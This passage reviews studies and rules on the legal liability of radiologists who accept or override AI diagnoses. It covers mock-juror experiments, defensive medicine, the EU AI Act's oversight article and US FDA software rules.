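A doctor who overrides an AI may also be considering the risk of a lawsuit. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reports on experiments by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues. They asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented malpractice cases, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives most of the figures for the brain bleed case.

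| What jurors read about the AI | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | 33% |
| AI found the bleed, and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7 per cent of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Jurors who had learned how often the AI raises false alarms were less likely to blame a radiologist for disagreeing with it.

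Jurors have some reason to be stricter with a doctor who ignored an AI's warning, since that doctor had more information than one who worked alone. But in a lawsuit, they see only a case in which the warning was right. Suppose a radiologist dismisses 1,000 of an AI's warnings, and 980 of them are false. The 20 patients whose disease the radiologist missed may sue, and their jurors won't hear about the 980 who avoided further tests. The safest course for the radiologist is to order another scan for all 1,000. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, although *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that nobody has yet tested whether AI increases it.

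*Augmentation or erosion?* explains that a doctor may be liable for accepting a wrong AI recommendation as well as for rejecting a right one. The experiments covered only missed diseases, so they do not show how jurors would treat a doctor who gave a harmful treatment on the AI's advice.

A later experiment by Bernstein's group tested whether reading a scan before seeing the AI's result could help protect radiologists from blame. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes two versions of the story given to jurors. In one, the radiologist read the brain scan once, with the AI's result on view. In the other, the radiologist read it twice, first without the result and then with it. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions. About 75 per cent of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after one reading, compared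 with 53 per cent after two, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

So jurors gave credit for effort that had not helped the patient. In the experiments with physicians and medical students, answering before seeing the AI's advice did not measurably improve accuracy either. Double reading for legal reasons would also use up some of the time that AI is supposed to save. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second reading reduces blame when the AI also misses the disease.

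Software companies can use the human in the loop as a legal defence. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not held liable, because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants developers held responsible, along with hospitals that make a product compulsory.

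### European and American rules

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, addresses automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of this tendency, and disregard or reverse the output. These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The original law set them to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

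The evidence suggests that people will struggle to do what Article 14 expects. Few participants in the heart-sound experiment noticed that the AI had got worse, and teaching Skitka's students about automation bias reduced only one of their two kinds of error. A provider could meet its duty to make oversight possible even if no one checks how many errors the overseers catch.

In the United States, by contrast, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Among other conditions, the software must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on those recommendations. In its guidance on this condition, the FDA asks developers to describe the software's logic, data and testing in plain language. Software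 that analyses medical images does not qualify, so the colonoscopy and mammography systems count as devices regardless of how well their output is explained.

The American condition concerns what doctors can review, but they often don't review it. For example, flaws in GPT-4's reasoning made little difference to how often the radiologists in Spitzer's study followed its correct diagnoses. Doctors also can't determine from a description of how developers tested the software whether its advice is right for a particular patient.

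The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. The American Medical Association wants the law to require companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Error rates would help doctors decide which advice to check. Bernstein's experiments suggest that jurors who knew the error rates would also be more lenient towards a doctor who had good reason to disagree with the AI.
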